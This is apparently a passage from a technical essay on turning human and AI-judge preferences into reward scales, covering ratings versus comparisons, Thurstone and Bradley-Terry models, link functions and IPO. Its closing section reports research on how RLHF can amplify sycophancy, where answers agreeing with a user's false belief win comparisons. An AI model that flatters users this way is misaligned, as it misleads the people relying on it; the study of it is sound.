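| Different scores, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Lower-scored answer chosen | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise this as 60% disagreement, which overstates the problem because most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format but not in the other. Reversals are less common, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

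Ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for many of the human reversals. Bansal and colleagues found only 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, counting half a point when just one side called a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would need the same people to rate and compare all the answers twice. They could then see whether ratings and choices disagree more often than two rounds of ratings or two rounds of choices do.

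Bansal and colleagues also suggest that people look for different things when rating answers than when choosing between them, but their evidence conflicts on which format favors dense answers. Their abstract describes people who gave higher ratings to dense answers but chose the accurate ones. In an example from the body of the paper, people chose the dense answer, while raters marked it down for its density.

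The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the answers directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, a difference too small to show which model was better with 553 prompts.

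Newer AI judges also give scores that conflict with their own comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that both scored and compared answers to 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons 77.7% of the time. When all six answers came from one model, the match rate was 41.5% for GPT-5-Chat and 32.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts, including a tie, would produce a match about a third of the time.

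*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI judges are often least consistent on the pairs that matter least for ranking, because mistakes between near-equals hardly change the order. Such mistakes are less of a concern for ranking chatbots than for training a policy, where the competing answers all come from one model and are often close in quality.

Many of the disagreements come from tied scores. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI judges assessed 403 pairs in which one answer used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. Scores from 1 to 5 favoured the right answer in 63.0% of cases, tied in 35.9%, and favoured the wrong answer in only about 1%. Side-by-side comparison was right 89.0% of the time. Breaking every tie at random would have raised the scores' accuracy to about 81%, so ties account for most of the gap. A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *What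 Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026), an AI judge scoring from 1 to 10 still gave both answers the same score in 42.78% of pairs, because most of its scores were 7, 8 or 9.

Some of these ties may be accurate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two AI judges that scored competing answers an average of just 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. When forced to choose, the judges picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed when they judged the same pair again. In such cases, a tie describes the judge's opinion better than a forced choice.

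Turning scores into choices therefore loses information. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues labelled the higher-rated answer as "chosen" and trained Bradley-Terry models on the resulting pairs, with comparatively poor results. They suspect that annotators approach rating and choosing with different expectations. Ratings and graded choices still matched closely in their data, but two features of the study should have brought them closer together than in Bansal's experiment. Annotators saw both answers while rating and made the choice straight afterwards, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar choices for each pair, which removes outliers.

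### Whether annotators use the categories alike

Annotators can agree about which answers are better and still use the rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated the aesthetic quality of images or designs from 1 to 5. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. If two such annotators each rate a different poem, the gap between the scores may reflect the annotators more than the poems. Subtracting each annotator's average would correct for differences in generosity, but it wouldn't make an annotator who uses mostly 1s and 5s comparable with one who uses mostly 2s, 3s and 4s.

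A family of models named after the statistician Georg Rasch separates these influences. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with four parts. It describes how likely a rater is to pick category k over the category just below it:

ln( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how much of the quality a text has, δ is how hard it is for any text to score highly on the question, and α is how severe the rater is. The threshold τₖ is the added difficulty of reaching category k from the category below.

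If the categories work as intended, the thresholds rise from each category to the next. Suppose a scale has three categories, and let x stand for θ − δ − α. If τ₂ is −1 and τ₃ is 1, the middle category is the most likely answer whenever x is between −1 and 1. If the two thresholds are swapped, the middle category is never the most likely answer. At x = 0, raters then pick it only 16% of the time, and pick the lowest and highest categories about 42% of the time each. Raters who treat the question as yes-or-no could produce this pattern, even if they all understand that 2 lies between 1 and 3.

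A rating scale can pass this test and still have unequal steps, because thresholds that are in order can be unevenly spaced. The model estimates the spacing in log-odds, so the distances depend on an assumed logistic formula, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model.

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The survey had ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and nine of them offered five categories. To get a scale that worked for the human ratings, they merged categories on eight of the ten questions, and five questions ended up with only two categories.

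Next, nine AI models answered the original questions for 5,990 of the comments. Their thresholds were in order for four questions, including those on respect and humiliation, but had no consistent order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. High agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that their categories form a working scale.

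The AI and human ratings ordered the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the distances matched less well. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the scale built from AI ratings than on the human scale. A policy trained on such scores would reflect the AI judges' spacing.

Helpfulness ratings may differ from hate speech ratings, where few comments reach the severe categories. For helpfulness, the rarely used categories tend to be the lowest ones. About 80% of the Alpaca answers that Bansal and colleagues collected scored above the midpoint of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), some AI judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison.

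### What averaging and anchors can repair

Ratings have practical advantages over pairwise comparisons. Rating six answers takes six judgments, while comparing every pair takes 15. Ratings can also record that both answers are bad, whereas a choice between two bad answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones.

Averaging over several raters can make scores very stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967. The reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996, where 1 is perfect. Asking raters to choose between answers doesn't automatically produce better agreement. Agreement on the graded choices in HelpSteer2-Preference was only 0.489 before Wang and colleagues removed outliers, though that figure uses a different measure and different answers from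 the 2026 study.

But averaging does not remove systematic errors. The panels in Li and colleagues' study gave highly reliable averages on all three scales, yet the agreement between people and models still changed with the scale. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar limit for AI judges that score chatbots against a general rubric. Adding test questions could not raise the reliability of a single judge's results above a ceiling of 0.600 to 0.798, depending on the set-up. When the judges instead compared each chatbot with a fixed baseline, the estimated ceiling was 0.986. That estimate is uncertain, but its lower bounds, 0.934 and 0.824, were both above every ceiling for rubric scores.

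Anchors address the systematic errors more directly by giving every rater the same point of comparison. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges scored answers from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. The reference raised the share of pairs in which the scores matched human preferences from 67.8% to 73.6%, averaged over 11 open models. The share rose less for two stronger OpenAI models, from 80.0% to 81.7%.

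The moral benchmark in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* may have helped for the same reason. Magnitude estimation both supplies a benchmark and changes the numbers people can use, so the benchmark could account for most of the improvement. If so, developers could add a benchmark to a 1–5 scale without asking annotators to judge ratios. The rubrics that Jo and colleagues tried were less successful, perhaps because judges given a written description still have to imagine their own examples.

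Direct scores can also outperform a scale built from comparisons. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examines pairs of texts that an AI model's direct scores and Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators judged these pairs without knowing which method favoured which text, and they mostly agreed with the direct scores. The two methods differed in judge as well as format, so the AI model may simply have judged more carefully than the original annotators.

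The comparison by Wang and colleagues is better controlled because they trained both kinds of reward model on the same prompts and answers. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. A standard Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and one that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on the weighted choices raised its score to 93.7, which suggests that each format provides information the other lacks. But RewardBench tests only the order of answers, so these results don't show whether the steps between ratings are equal.

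## Inferring a scale from how often one answer is chosen

A Bradley-Terry reward model estimates the distance between two answers from how often people choose one over the other, so annotators don't need to produce numbers. If people choose poem A over poem C 95% of the time, but over poem B only 73% of the time, then C is presumably further below A than B is. Psychologists call this indirect scaling, and Fechner's counting of just noticeable differences was an early example.

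### Thurstone's model

Early twentieth-century psychologists built scales for qualities that no instrument could measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) supplied a theory for these scales. It assumes that each time a person looks at a specimen, their impression is the specimen's usual value plus a random deviation. When comparing two specimens, the person picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment.

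For two poems, write u for utility and X for the deviation. The annotator chooses A if

u(A) + X(A) > u(B) + X(B)

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the deviations are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for every specimen. The difference between two such deviations is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Therefore

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × σ) )

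where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. We can also use the formula in reverse. If annotators choose A 73% of the time, z is 0.61, because 73% of the distribution lies below that value. The gap in utility is then 0.61 × √2 × σ, or about 0.87σ.

Thurstone's full law allows each specimen its own standard deviation and allows two impressions to rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ:

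u(A) − u(B) = z × √( σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2 × ρ × σ(A) × σ(B) )

If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Even if all pairs share one correlation, the calculation needs at least five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

The normal curve is partly a convention, since Thurstone defined the scale for a single observer as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the impressions normally distributed. Experiments could still contradict the theory, because the spacing that works for one specimen must also work for the specimens near it. Most preference data come from groups in which each person judges a pair only once, and applying the theory to such a group takes a further assumption. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" over particular features of the specimens.

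### Bradley-Terry and Luce's axiom

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same account if the deviations have a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. This distribution has a longer tail on the high side, and a deviation falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof that we can picture as a race between alarm clocks.

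Give each poem a clock that rings at a random time, at a constant average rate of v = e^u, so that better poems tend to ring sooner. The annotator picks the poem whose clock rings first. The probability density for clock A ringing at time t while clock B is still silent is

v(A) × e^(−v(A) × t) × e^(−v(B) × t)

Adding this up over all times gives

P(A chosen over B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

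This is the Bradley-Terry model with s set to 1. The race is equivalent to Thurstone's account because the negative logarithm of a clock's ringing time equals u plus a Gumbel deviation, so the first clock to ring belongs to the poem with the best impression. If we multiply all the deviations by s, the gap in the formula becomes (u(A) − u(B)) / s. Rearranging gives

ln( P(A chosen over B) / P(B chosen over A) ) = (u(A) − u(B)) / s

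The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, arrived at the same formula in 1959 without assuming anything about noise. Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. For three poems, it requires that

P(A from A, B and C) = P(A or B from A, B and C) × P(A from A and B)

Under Luce's choice axiom, adding poem C can take choices away from poems A and B, but it can't change the odds between them. Luce proved that choices satisfy the axiom only if each option has a positive value v and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total value of the options offered. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

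Gumbel noise always produces choices that satisfy Luce's axiom. Yellott showed that some other distributions make the same predictions for pairs, but that only the Gumbel distribution satisfies the axiom once people also choose among three options. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't determine the exact shape of the noise in each impression. The Bradley-Terry model requires only that the difference between the noise in two impressions be logistic.

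Yellott also gives a reason for singling out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose one tray holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and another holds ten identical copies of each. It seems reasonable that a person should be equally likely to take coffee from either tray. If every item gets independent noise from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The independence assumption is odd, though, since a person would hardly form ten unrelated impressions of ten identical cups of coffee.

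### The noise as the unit of measurement

Since choices depend only on the gap divided by s, they don't determine the zero or the unit of the rewards. Bierlaire makes the point about the unit in *Derivation of the logit model*, for choices among several options. The data determine only the product of a scale parameter (the inverse of s) and the other coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale parameter to 1. Bierlaire warns that this parameter still exists, even though analysts can't estimate it.

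Setting s to 1 makes the noise the unit of measurement. A reward gap of 1 is whatever difference in utility leads annotators to choose the better answer 73% of the time. Suppose a careful group of annotators has a noise scale of 1 and a hurried group has a noise scale of 2, but both groups value poem A 2 more than poem B. The careful group chooses A 88% of the time and the hurried group 73%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted separately to each group's choices gives a gap of 2 for the careful group and 1 for the hurried group.

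Without any noise, the scale would have no unit. Annotators would choose the better poem every time, so we could infer the order of the poems from their choices but not the distances between them. This method therefore needs annotators to make some errors, whereas most measurements improve as errors shrink.

### Why the gaps must add up

Suppose annotators choose poem A over poem B 73% of the time and poem B over poem C 88% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1, and their logarithms are 1 and 2. If log-odds measure gaps in utility, the gap between A and C must be 3. That means odds of about 20 to 1, so annotators should choose A over C 95% of the time. Thurstone's simplest model predicts 96%, and Yellott notes that Luce had found the two models' predictions for pairs virtually identical.

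The model can always fit the first two percentages, because some gap in reward matches any percentage between 0 and 100. Those two gaps determine what the third percentage should be, so comparing A with C tests the model. If annotators chose A over C just 80% of the time, no set of three rewards could reproduce all three results.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that Luce's axiom places no restriction on choices between pairs. For pairs, the testable content of the model is the additivity of log-odds. We can also write it as a rule about loops:

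P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)

In the example, both sides are about 3%. If the three comparisons are independent, annotators are equally likely to prefer the poems in a circle in either direction. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that choice frequencies fit the model if and only if the products match around every loop in the data. If there are no loops, the model fits whatever people chose.

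When a dataset has only two answers to each prompt, annotators never compare either one with a third. Their choices therefore can't show whether log-odds add up (whether the log-odds of choosing A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C) unless we also make assumptions about how answers to different prompts resemble each other.

### How reward models differ from tournaments

The Bradley-Terry model suits tournaments, where the same competitors meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a public ranking of chatbots with the data for a reward model. The ranking used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. Preference data often contain only one comparison for every two answers, or N/2 comparisons for N answers. That is far too few to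 estimate a separate score for each answer from random pairings, which requires the number of comparisons to grow at least as fast as N × log(N).

A single choice can't determine the gap between two poems' scores. If an annotator chooses poem A once, A has won 100% of its comparisons, and its log-odds are infinite. A procedure that gave each poem an independent score would keep widening the gap forever.

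Statisticians faced a similar problem when they wanted to rate sports teams that had not yet played. They predicted each team's strength from features such as its players or its funding. In 1973, Springall used a weighted sum of features to do this. A reward model replaces the features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network can then score two poems that no annotator has seen because it has learned from similar texts.

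The observed frequencies now come from many different pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a rhyming poem and an unrhymed one, and annotators choose the rhyming poem in 73 of them. If the network detects no other relevant difference, it will score the rhyming poem about 1 higher than the unrhymed one. This gap would be correct if annotators had a 73% chance of choosing the rhyming poem in every pair. But they would have made the same choices if the rhyming poem was obviously better in 73 pairs and obviously worse in the other 27, for reasons the network didn't detect. In that case, a gap of 1 would be wrong for every pair.

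Sun and colleagues prove that sharing information between pairs can make the network's reward gaps approach the true ones, over most of the range of possible embeddings, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything relevant to an answer's utility, that utility varies smoothly with the embedding, and that the fitting procedure comes close to the best possible fit. It also assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it can't serve as evidence for that model.

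Even when the assumptions hold, choices that nearly all favor one answer give poor estimates of distance. An increase from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while an increase from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are close in reward. Thurstone dealt with the same problem by giving one-sided results less weight, so that a result of 55% counts about nine times as much as one of 99% from the same number of judgments.

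Sun and colleagues also question whether developers need accurate distances. They argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether each answer won can do that too. The right order is enough for someone who generates several answers and keeps the best one, but training a policy to maximise average reward requires more, as the cautious and bold styles of goldfish poem showed.

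### From choices to utilities

The argument that log-odds measure utility rests on four premises:

1. Each answer to a prompt has one fixed utility.
2. Annotators compare those utilities, with some noise, and choose the answer that seems better.
3. The noise is equally large for every pair and every annotator.
4. The noise in the comparison has a logistic distribution.

Together, these four assumptions imply that the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in utility, measured in units of noise. Each assumption is open to doubt. Annotators may have no settled preference between two poems, or may judge how polished the poems look instead of how good they are. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone doubted that noise was equal even among school compositions, since some are harder to judge than others.

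The premises also don't specify where the noise comes from. Thurstone began with one person whose impressions fluctuate. In the version Sun and colleagues spell out, each annotator would always make the same choice, and the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair. A result of 73% then means that 73% of annotators prefer A. If every annotator thought A was slightly better, A would win every time, and the inferred gap would be unbounded. Under this interpretation, the choices measure how widely people agree, which may have little to do with how strongly any of them feels.

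Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, present indirect evidence against the logistic distribution. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts were more tightly clustered than a logistic curve and had thinner tails. The evidence is indirect because the premise is about the noise in judgments of a given pair, and these amounts also vary because some pairs differ more than others.

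Developers who train a policy on the rewards also treat reward gaps as measures of importance. If three prompts are equally common and the KL penalty is unchanged, maximising average reward favours a policy whose answers score 3 lower on one prompt and 2 higher on each of the other two. That change is an improvement only if the gaps reflect how much each difference matters.

### A spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error

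Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would reject the worse answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally important.

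"Nearly every time" covers a wide range of rates, so the two errors could still have very different log-odds. If annotators reject the spelling mistake 99% of the time and the medical error 99.9999% of the time, the log-odds are 4.6 and 13.8. About a thousand judgments of each pair would show that the rates differ, but measuring the difference in log-odds would take millions. If annotators pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, the recorded rates would be about 98% and 99%, with log-odds of only 3.9 and 4.6. Even without these slips, log-odds of 13.8 would make the medical error only three times as important as the spelling mistake. For the model to treat it as a hundred times as important, annotators would have to reject it with odds of about 10²⁰⁰ to 1.

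Thurstone's full law offers one explanation of the spelling case. Two nearly identical answers should make nearly identical impressions, so their deviations should be highly correlated. When annotators choose one answer 99% of the time, z is 2.33. The gap in utility is then 3.3σ if the deviations are independent, but only 0.33σ if their correlation is 0.99. A model that assumes independent noise would therefore overstate the value of correcting the spelling by a factor of ten. If this explanation is right, the premise of equal noise is false because this comparison is much less noisy than usual.

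It's also possible that the noise is equal and that annotators see two equally large differences in correctness, without considering what would happen to someone who followed the advice. Then the log-odds accurately measure what annotators compared, and the mistake is treating them as measures of importance. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

### Building a large gap from small ones

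The best defense of the Bradley-Terry model is that developers can combine several lopsided comparisons. Suppose three answers respond to the same medical question. Answer A is accurate, B is the same answer with a spelling mistake, and C is dangerous. If annotators choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, the reward gap between A and C is 9.2, twice the gap between A and B, so the model no longer treats the dangerous answer and the spelling mistake as equally bad.

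More answers can extend the scale further. One answer might leave out a minor warning, the next might be vague about the dose, and another might recommend slightly too much. If there are 20 steps from the accurate answer to the dangerous one, and annotators prefer the safer answer 73% of the time at each step, the gaps add up to 20. That means odds of about 485 million to 1, which no developer could measure by comparing the two ends directly. If the model is correct, adding intermediate answers can't inflate a small gap, because the steps between A and B must still add up to 4.6.

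Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that choice frequencies can establish the relative utilities of answers only if the answers are connected by an unbroken chain of comparisons, in each of which the worse answer sometimes wins. If a dangerous answer loses every comparison, we can infer that its utility is far below the others, but not how far.

The noise must also be equally large at every link, and small errors in the percentages accumulate. If the true figure at each step were 70% instead of 73%, the total gap would be 17 instead of 20. Because real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, the network has to build most of the chain from answers to different prompts. This works only if, for example, being vague about a dose lowers an answer's utility by a similar amount across prompts.

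Even with a perfect chain, reward gaps wouldn't measure importance. If an editor made 20 small revisions to a dull poem about a goldfish, and annotators preferred each version to the previous one 73% of the time, the gap between the first and last versions would also be 20, the same as the gap between dangerous and accurate medical advice. Fechner assumed that every just noticeable difference adds the same amount to a sensation. Treating these two gaps as equally important requires a similar assumption, that a barely noticeable improvement in a poem's rhythm matters as much as a barely noticeable improvement in medical safety.

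## What changes when the assumed link function is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic link. Any increasing curve would put two answers in the same order, but the choice of curve also determines how far apart they are in reward.

Suppose annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time in one pair and 99% in another. The table shows the reward gaps we would infer under three links, with s set to 1. The probit link is the normal curve from Thurstone's simplest model. The linear link adds the gap to one half, so a gap of 0.25 means a choice rate of 75%, and the rate is capped at 100%.

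| | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gap at 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 0.49 |
| Second gap divided by first | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The three links use different units, so only the ratios in the last row are comparable. These ratios differ enough to change what a policy learns, even though the annotators' choices are the same in all three cases. Suppose five prompts are equally common, and a new style would improve the answers to four of them by the smaller gap and worsen the answer to the fifth by the larger gap. Under the logistic link, the gains add up to 4.39 and the loss is 4.60, so training for average reward works against the new style. Under the probit link, the gains add up to 2.70 and the loss is 2.33, so training favours it. The linear link favours it even more clearly, with total gains of 1.00 and a loss of 0.49.

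### Telling the links apart

Choices among three answers can test a link, because the gaps have to add up. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, write this condition in a form that covers both the logistic and probit links:

P(A over C) = F( F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C)) )

Here F⁻¹ converts each choice rate into a gap, and F converts the sum of the gaps into a predicted rate. With the earlier rates of 73% for A over B and 88% for B over C, the logistic link predicts 95.2% for A over C and the probit link predicts 96.3%. The linear link predicts 100%, so a few choices of C over A would rule out the linear link.

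Telling the logistic and probit links apart takes far more data. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 2,700 judgments of A against C for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If we had to estimate all three rates, we would need more than 4,500 judgments of each pair, while most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair.

More lopsided pairs make the two links easier to tell apart, but they also make the test more sensitive to annotator mistakes. If A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A should lose to C 1.8% of the time under the logistic link and 0.9% under the probit link. But if the annotators' noise follows the probit link and they also press the wrong button 1% of the time, the same two observed rates would have A losing to C about 1.7% of the time, and we would probably conclude that the link was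 logistic.

So developers can reject a badly wrong link function, but they will rarely have enough data to choose between the two standard ones, even when the choice would change what the policy learns.

### Gaps that grow without limit

Under the probit link, as under the logistic one, a choice rate of 100% implies an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work out what this does to a policy. Write π for the best policy under the usual objective and π₀ for the starting model. Then

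π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

If A and B start out equally likely, a reward gap of 4.6 (a 99% choice rate under the logistic link) and a strong penalty of β = 10 give A a probability of 61%. An infinite gap gives A a probability of 100% whatever β is, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near its starting point.

Small samples of annotators are often unanimous where a larger group rarely would be. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator's label can't show any disagreement. DPO can therefore drive the probability of a rejected answer towards zero on very little evidence. A separate reward model gives some accidental protection because in practice it underfits, assigning moderate reward gaps where an exact fit to the data would require infinite ones. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this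 underfitting crucial to keeping the policy close to the starting model.

They demonstrated the problem with three abstract answers, comparing each pair once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO learned to always choose A at every penalty strength they tried. Stopping training early would have limited the damage. The effect may also be less extreme in practice, because a language model learns from many similar pairs at once, but they left testing this to later work.

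Near-certain choices also make predictions about other pairs unstable. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, annotators choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C only 2% of the time. Two reward models reproduce the second rate exactly but miss the first by about one percentage point, with one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. For A against C, a pair neither was trained on, the first model predicts that A wins 99.5% of the time and the second predicts 50%. These predictions differ because the reward gap between A and B is 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second, and the gap of −3.9 between B and C fully cancels only the smaller one.

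Replacing the logistic curve with a probit curve wouldn't remove this sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that it can exceed any bound for every smooth, symmetric link that keeps rising towards 100% without reaching it. The linear link avoids the problem only because it reaches certainty at a finite gap, which also makes it easy to refute with three answers.

To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The training data preferred the first animal to the second 99% of the time. The preference for the second over the third varied from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and no example compared the first with the third. The models' preference for the first over the third changed from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after fairly small changes in the data. But some of these shifts occurred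 where the theory doesn't predict high sensitivity, perhaps because the model was already biased toward some animals or because the training was imperfect. The experiment therefore supports the general concern about sensitivity to the data more strongly than it supports the theory's exact formula.

### Replacing log-odds with win rates

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a remedy called identity preference optimization (IPO). They start from a general objective:

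average of Ψ( P(y over y′) ) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The answer y comes from the policy being trained, and y′ comes from whatever model wrote the answers in the dataset. The function Ψ determines the reward for a given choice rate. If Ψ converts rates to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the rates as they are, so an answer's reward is its average win rate, which cannot exceed 1.

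Take two answers that are equally common in the dataset and equally likely under the starting model, and suppose annotators always choose A. Half of A's opponents are copies of A, which count as even contests, so A's average win rate is 75% and B's is 25%. The gap is 0.5, and the best policy gives A a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.5/β))

This is 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1, and 99% when β is 0.1. The penalty works again, even though the annotators are unanimous.

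Developers don't have to estimate win rates to use IPO. For each labelled pair, they compute how far the policy has shifted towards the chosen answer:

h = ln( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − ln( π₀(chosen) / π₀(rejected) )

The training then minimises (h − 1/(2β))², so every pair has the same target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that this target can be too small to correct a strong initial bias. If the starting model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the chosen one, h must exceed 3 before the policy prefers the chosen answer, and the target is that large only if β is below about 0.17.

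IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model, but it still puts answers on a particular scale. Suppose annotators choose A over B with probability p. A share p of the labels then pulls the shift towards 1/(2β), and the rest pull it equally far in the other direction. The squared loss is smallest at the average of these targets, where

β × h = p − 1/2

A linear link implies this same gap. Choice rates of 75% and 99% give gaps of 0.25 and 0.49, as in the table above. IPO doesn't need the linear link to describe annotators accurately, because its objective is to win comparisons as often as possible. But that objective doesn't account for how much each win matters. If annotators reject a spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error equally often, IPO gives the two errors equal weight, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

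The scale also depends on which answers are in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit formula for IPO's best policy in which the sampling of answers and the starting model enter separately. Suppose three answers have utilities of 0, 2 and 4, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If nearly all the opponents in the dataset have a utility of 0, the three answers win 50%, 88% and 98% of their comparisons, so the gap between the lower two win rates is almost four times the gap between the upper two. If nearly all the opponents have a utility of 4, the answers win 2%, 12% and 50%, and the upper gap is almost four times the lower one. The order of the answers stays the same, but training on the two datasets could lead a policy to opposite choices between a safe style and a risky one.

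### When the misfit reverses a conclusion

The choice of link can also change which of two groups of answers has the higher average reward. For example, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that answers that agree with a user's false belief can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than answers that correct it, if a few of the agreeing answers lose badly enough.

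For example, suppose all the correcting answers are equally good. Of the agreeing answers, 90% beat them 75% of the time, and the other 10% lose to them 99.999% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about two thirds of comparisons overall. Their average reward is 0.16 lower than that of the correcting answers under the logistic link, but 0.18 higher under the probit link. A developer would need hundreds of thousands of judgments just to establish that the weaker 10% lose this often.

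An appendix to the same paper contains a stranger case, with four answers to one prompt. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The starting model produces them 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and annotators choose between them as follows:

| Pair | First answer chosen |
|---|---|
| a or b | 49.1% |
| a or c | 41.4% |
| a or d | 12.6% |
| b or c | 35.6% |
| b or d | 98.0% |
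| c or d | 5.6% |

On average, the annotators favour the agreeing answers by 0.316 in log-odds, taken over the four pairs that contain one answer of each kind and weighted by how often the starting model produces each pair's answers. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, this would also be the difference in average reward between the two groups. But when Shapira and colleagues fitted the model to all six pairs, the rewards of a, b, c and d were −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, and the average reward was 0.066 higher for the correcting answers. Someone who looked only at the log-odds would expect training to make the policy more sycophantic, but gentle training on the fitted rewards would make it slightly less so.

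The 98% win rate of b over d has log-odds of 3.9, which dominates the average. The fitted model must match six choice rates with only four numbers, and it gives the most weight to the most common pair, b and c, where c usually wins.

No increasing link could fit these choices, so the logistic curve isn't really the problem. Annotators usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so b's reward would have to be higher than itself. The choices violate the more basic assumption that each answer has a single utility. The link still affects the summary, though. If we average the choice rates instead of the log-odds, as a linear scale would, the correcting answers win 51.6% of the mixed comparisons, which agrees with the fitted rewards.

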